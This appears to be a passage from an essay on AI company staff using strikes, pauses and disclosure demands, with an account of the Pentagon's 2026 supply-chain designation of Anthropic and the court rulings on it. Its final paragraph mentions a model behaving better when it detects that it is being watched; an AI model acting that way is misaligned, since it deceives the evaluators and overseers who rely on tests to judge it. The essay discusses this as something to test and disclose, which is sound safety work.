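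American presidents can intervene more easily in strikes at private companies. If a strike affects a substantial part of an industry and threatens national health or safety, a president can ask a court to suspend it for up to 80 days. In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld such an order against half a million steelworkers, partly because missile and submarine programmes needed the steel. A strike at one AI company might be too small to qualify. A joint strike at all the leading companies would do the most to stop rivals from taking over the work, but it would also be much more likely to qualify.

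The government could also use the Defense Production Act. According to the California court, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic in February 2026 that he might use it to make the company supply its models without restrictions. The Act applies to companies, though, and the American constitution forbids forced labour, so researchers could still resign. If they did, the government would have a model but fewer people able to improve it.

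### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. He used two laws to do this, which is why two courts have reached different results.

In August 2026 the California court struck down the designation made under one law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. It also blocked President Trump's ban on federal agencies using Claude and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company. The court found that Anthropic had no way to access a model once the Pentagon was using it. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while similar limits were in force.

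On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, two of the judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, and one called the technology "a fundamental black box".

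On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (D.C. Circuit case record). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The court had announced no decision by early December, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its supply chain, although the wider bans were no longer in force.

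The majority's reasoning could be more dangerous for a union than it was for Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, complains that a supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Anthropic's contract gave it no way to switch its model off. Staff who could stop maintaining a military model during a war would come much closer to having that power. A union's position would be stronger if it settled its limits before the company signed a contract and, like Anthropic's chief executive, promised an orderly handover if the customer left.

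The designation also puts financial pressure on staff without affecting their jobs. Employees own shares in Anthropic, which says it has lost billions of dollars in business shortly before it hopes to go public. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Congress could remove that threat. The LessWrong post *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a defence bill that would stop the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

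### What a partial norm can still achieve

Some norms are useful even if nobody else adopts them. A company that tests its models properly makes its own users safer whatever its rivals do, but refusing to build a targeting system doesn't make the people in danger any safer if a rival builds the same one. Organised staff in one company or country will therefore usually improve safety more by demanding testing, security and disclosure than by refusing a particular customer.

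A pause by the leading companies could also slow the developers behind them, who learn from published research and can train their models on a stronger model's answers. Suppose a follower is three months behind and owes half its progress to the leaders. If the leaders pause, the follower moves at half speed and takes six months to catch up instead of three. Nobody knows the true share, and Chinese companies do plenty of original research. The pause would have to include all the leading American companies, because the follower could learn from any that kept going.

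Even a short delay can be valuable if others use it to prepare. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cyber skills, a company that finds its new model can break into common software has roughly that long before anyone can download a similar one. If its staff insist on warning software makers before release, the makers could fix many of the faults in time. Those fixes would also protect people from the Chinese model, even without any agreement from China.

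Disclosure spreads in much the same way. If staff make one company publish a test showing that its model behaves better when it detects that it is being watched, researchers elsewhere can run the test on other models, including any whose weights they can download. Regulators can then ask other companies for their results. The European Union's rules on general-purpose models apply to foreign companies that sell there, so a test first demanded by staff in London could become a condition of selling a Chinese model in Paris.
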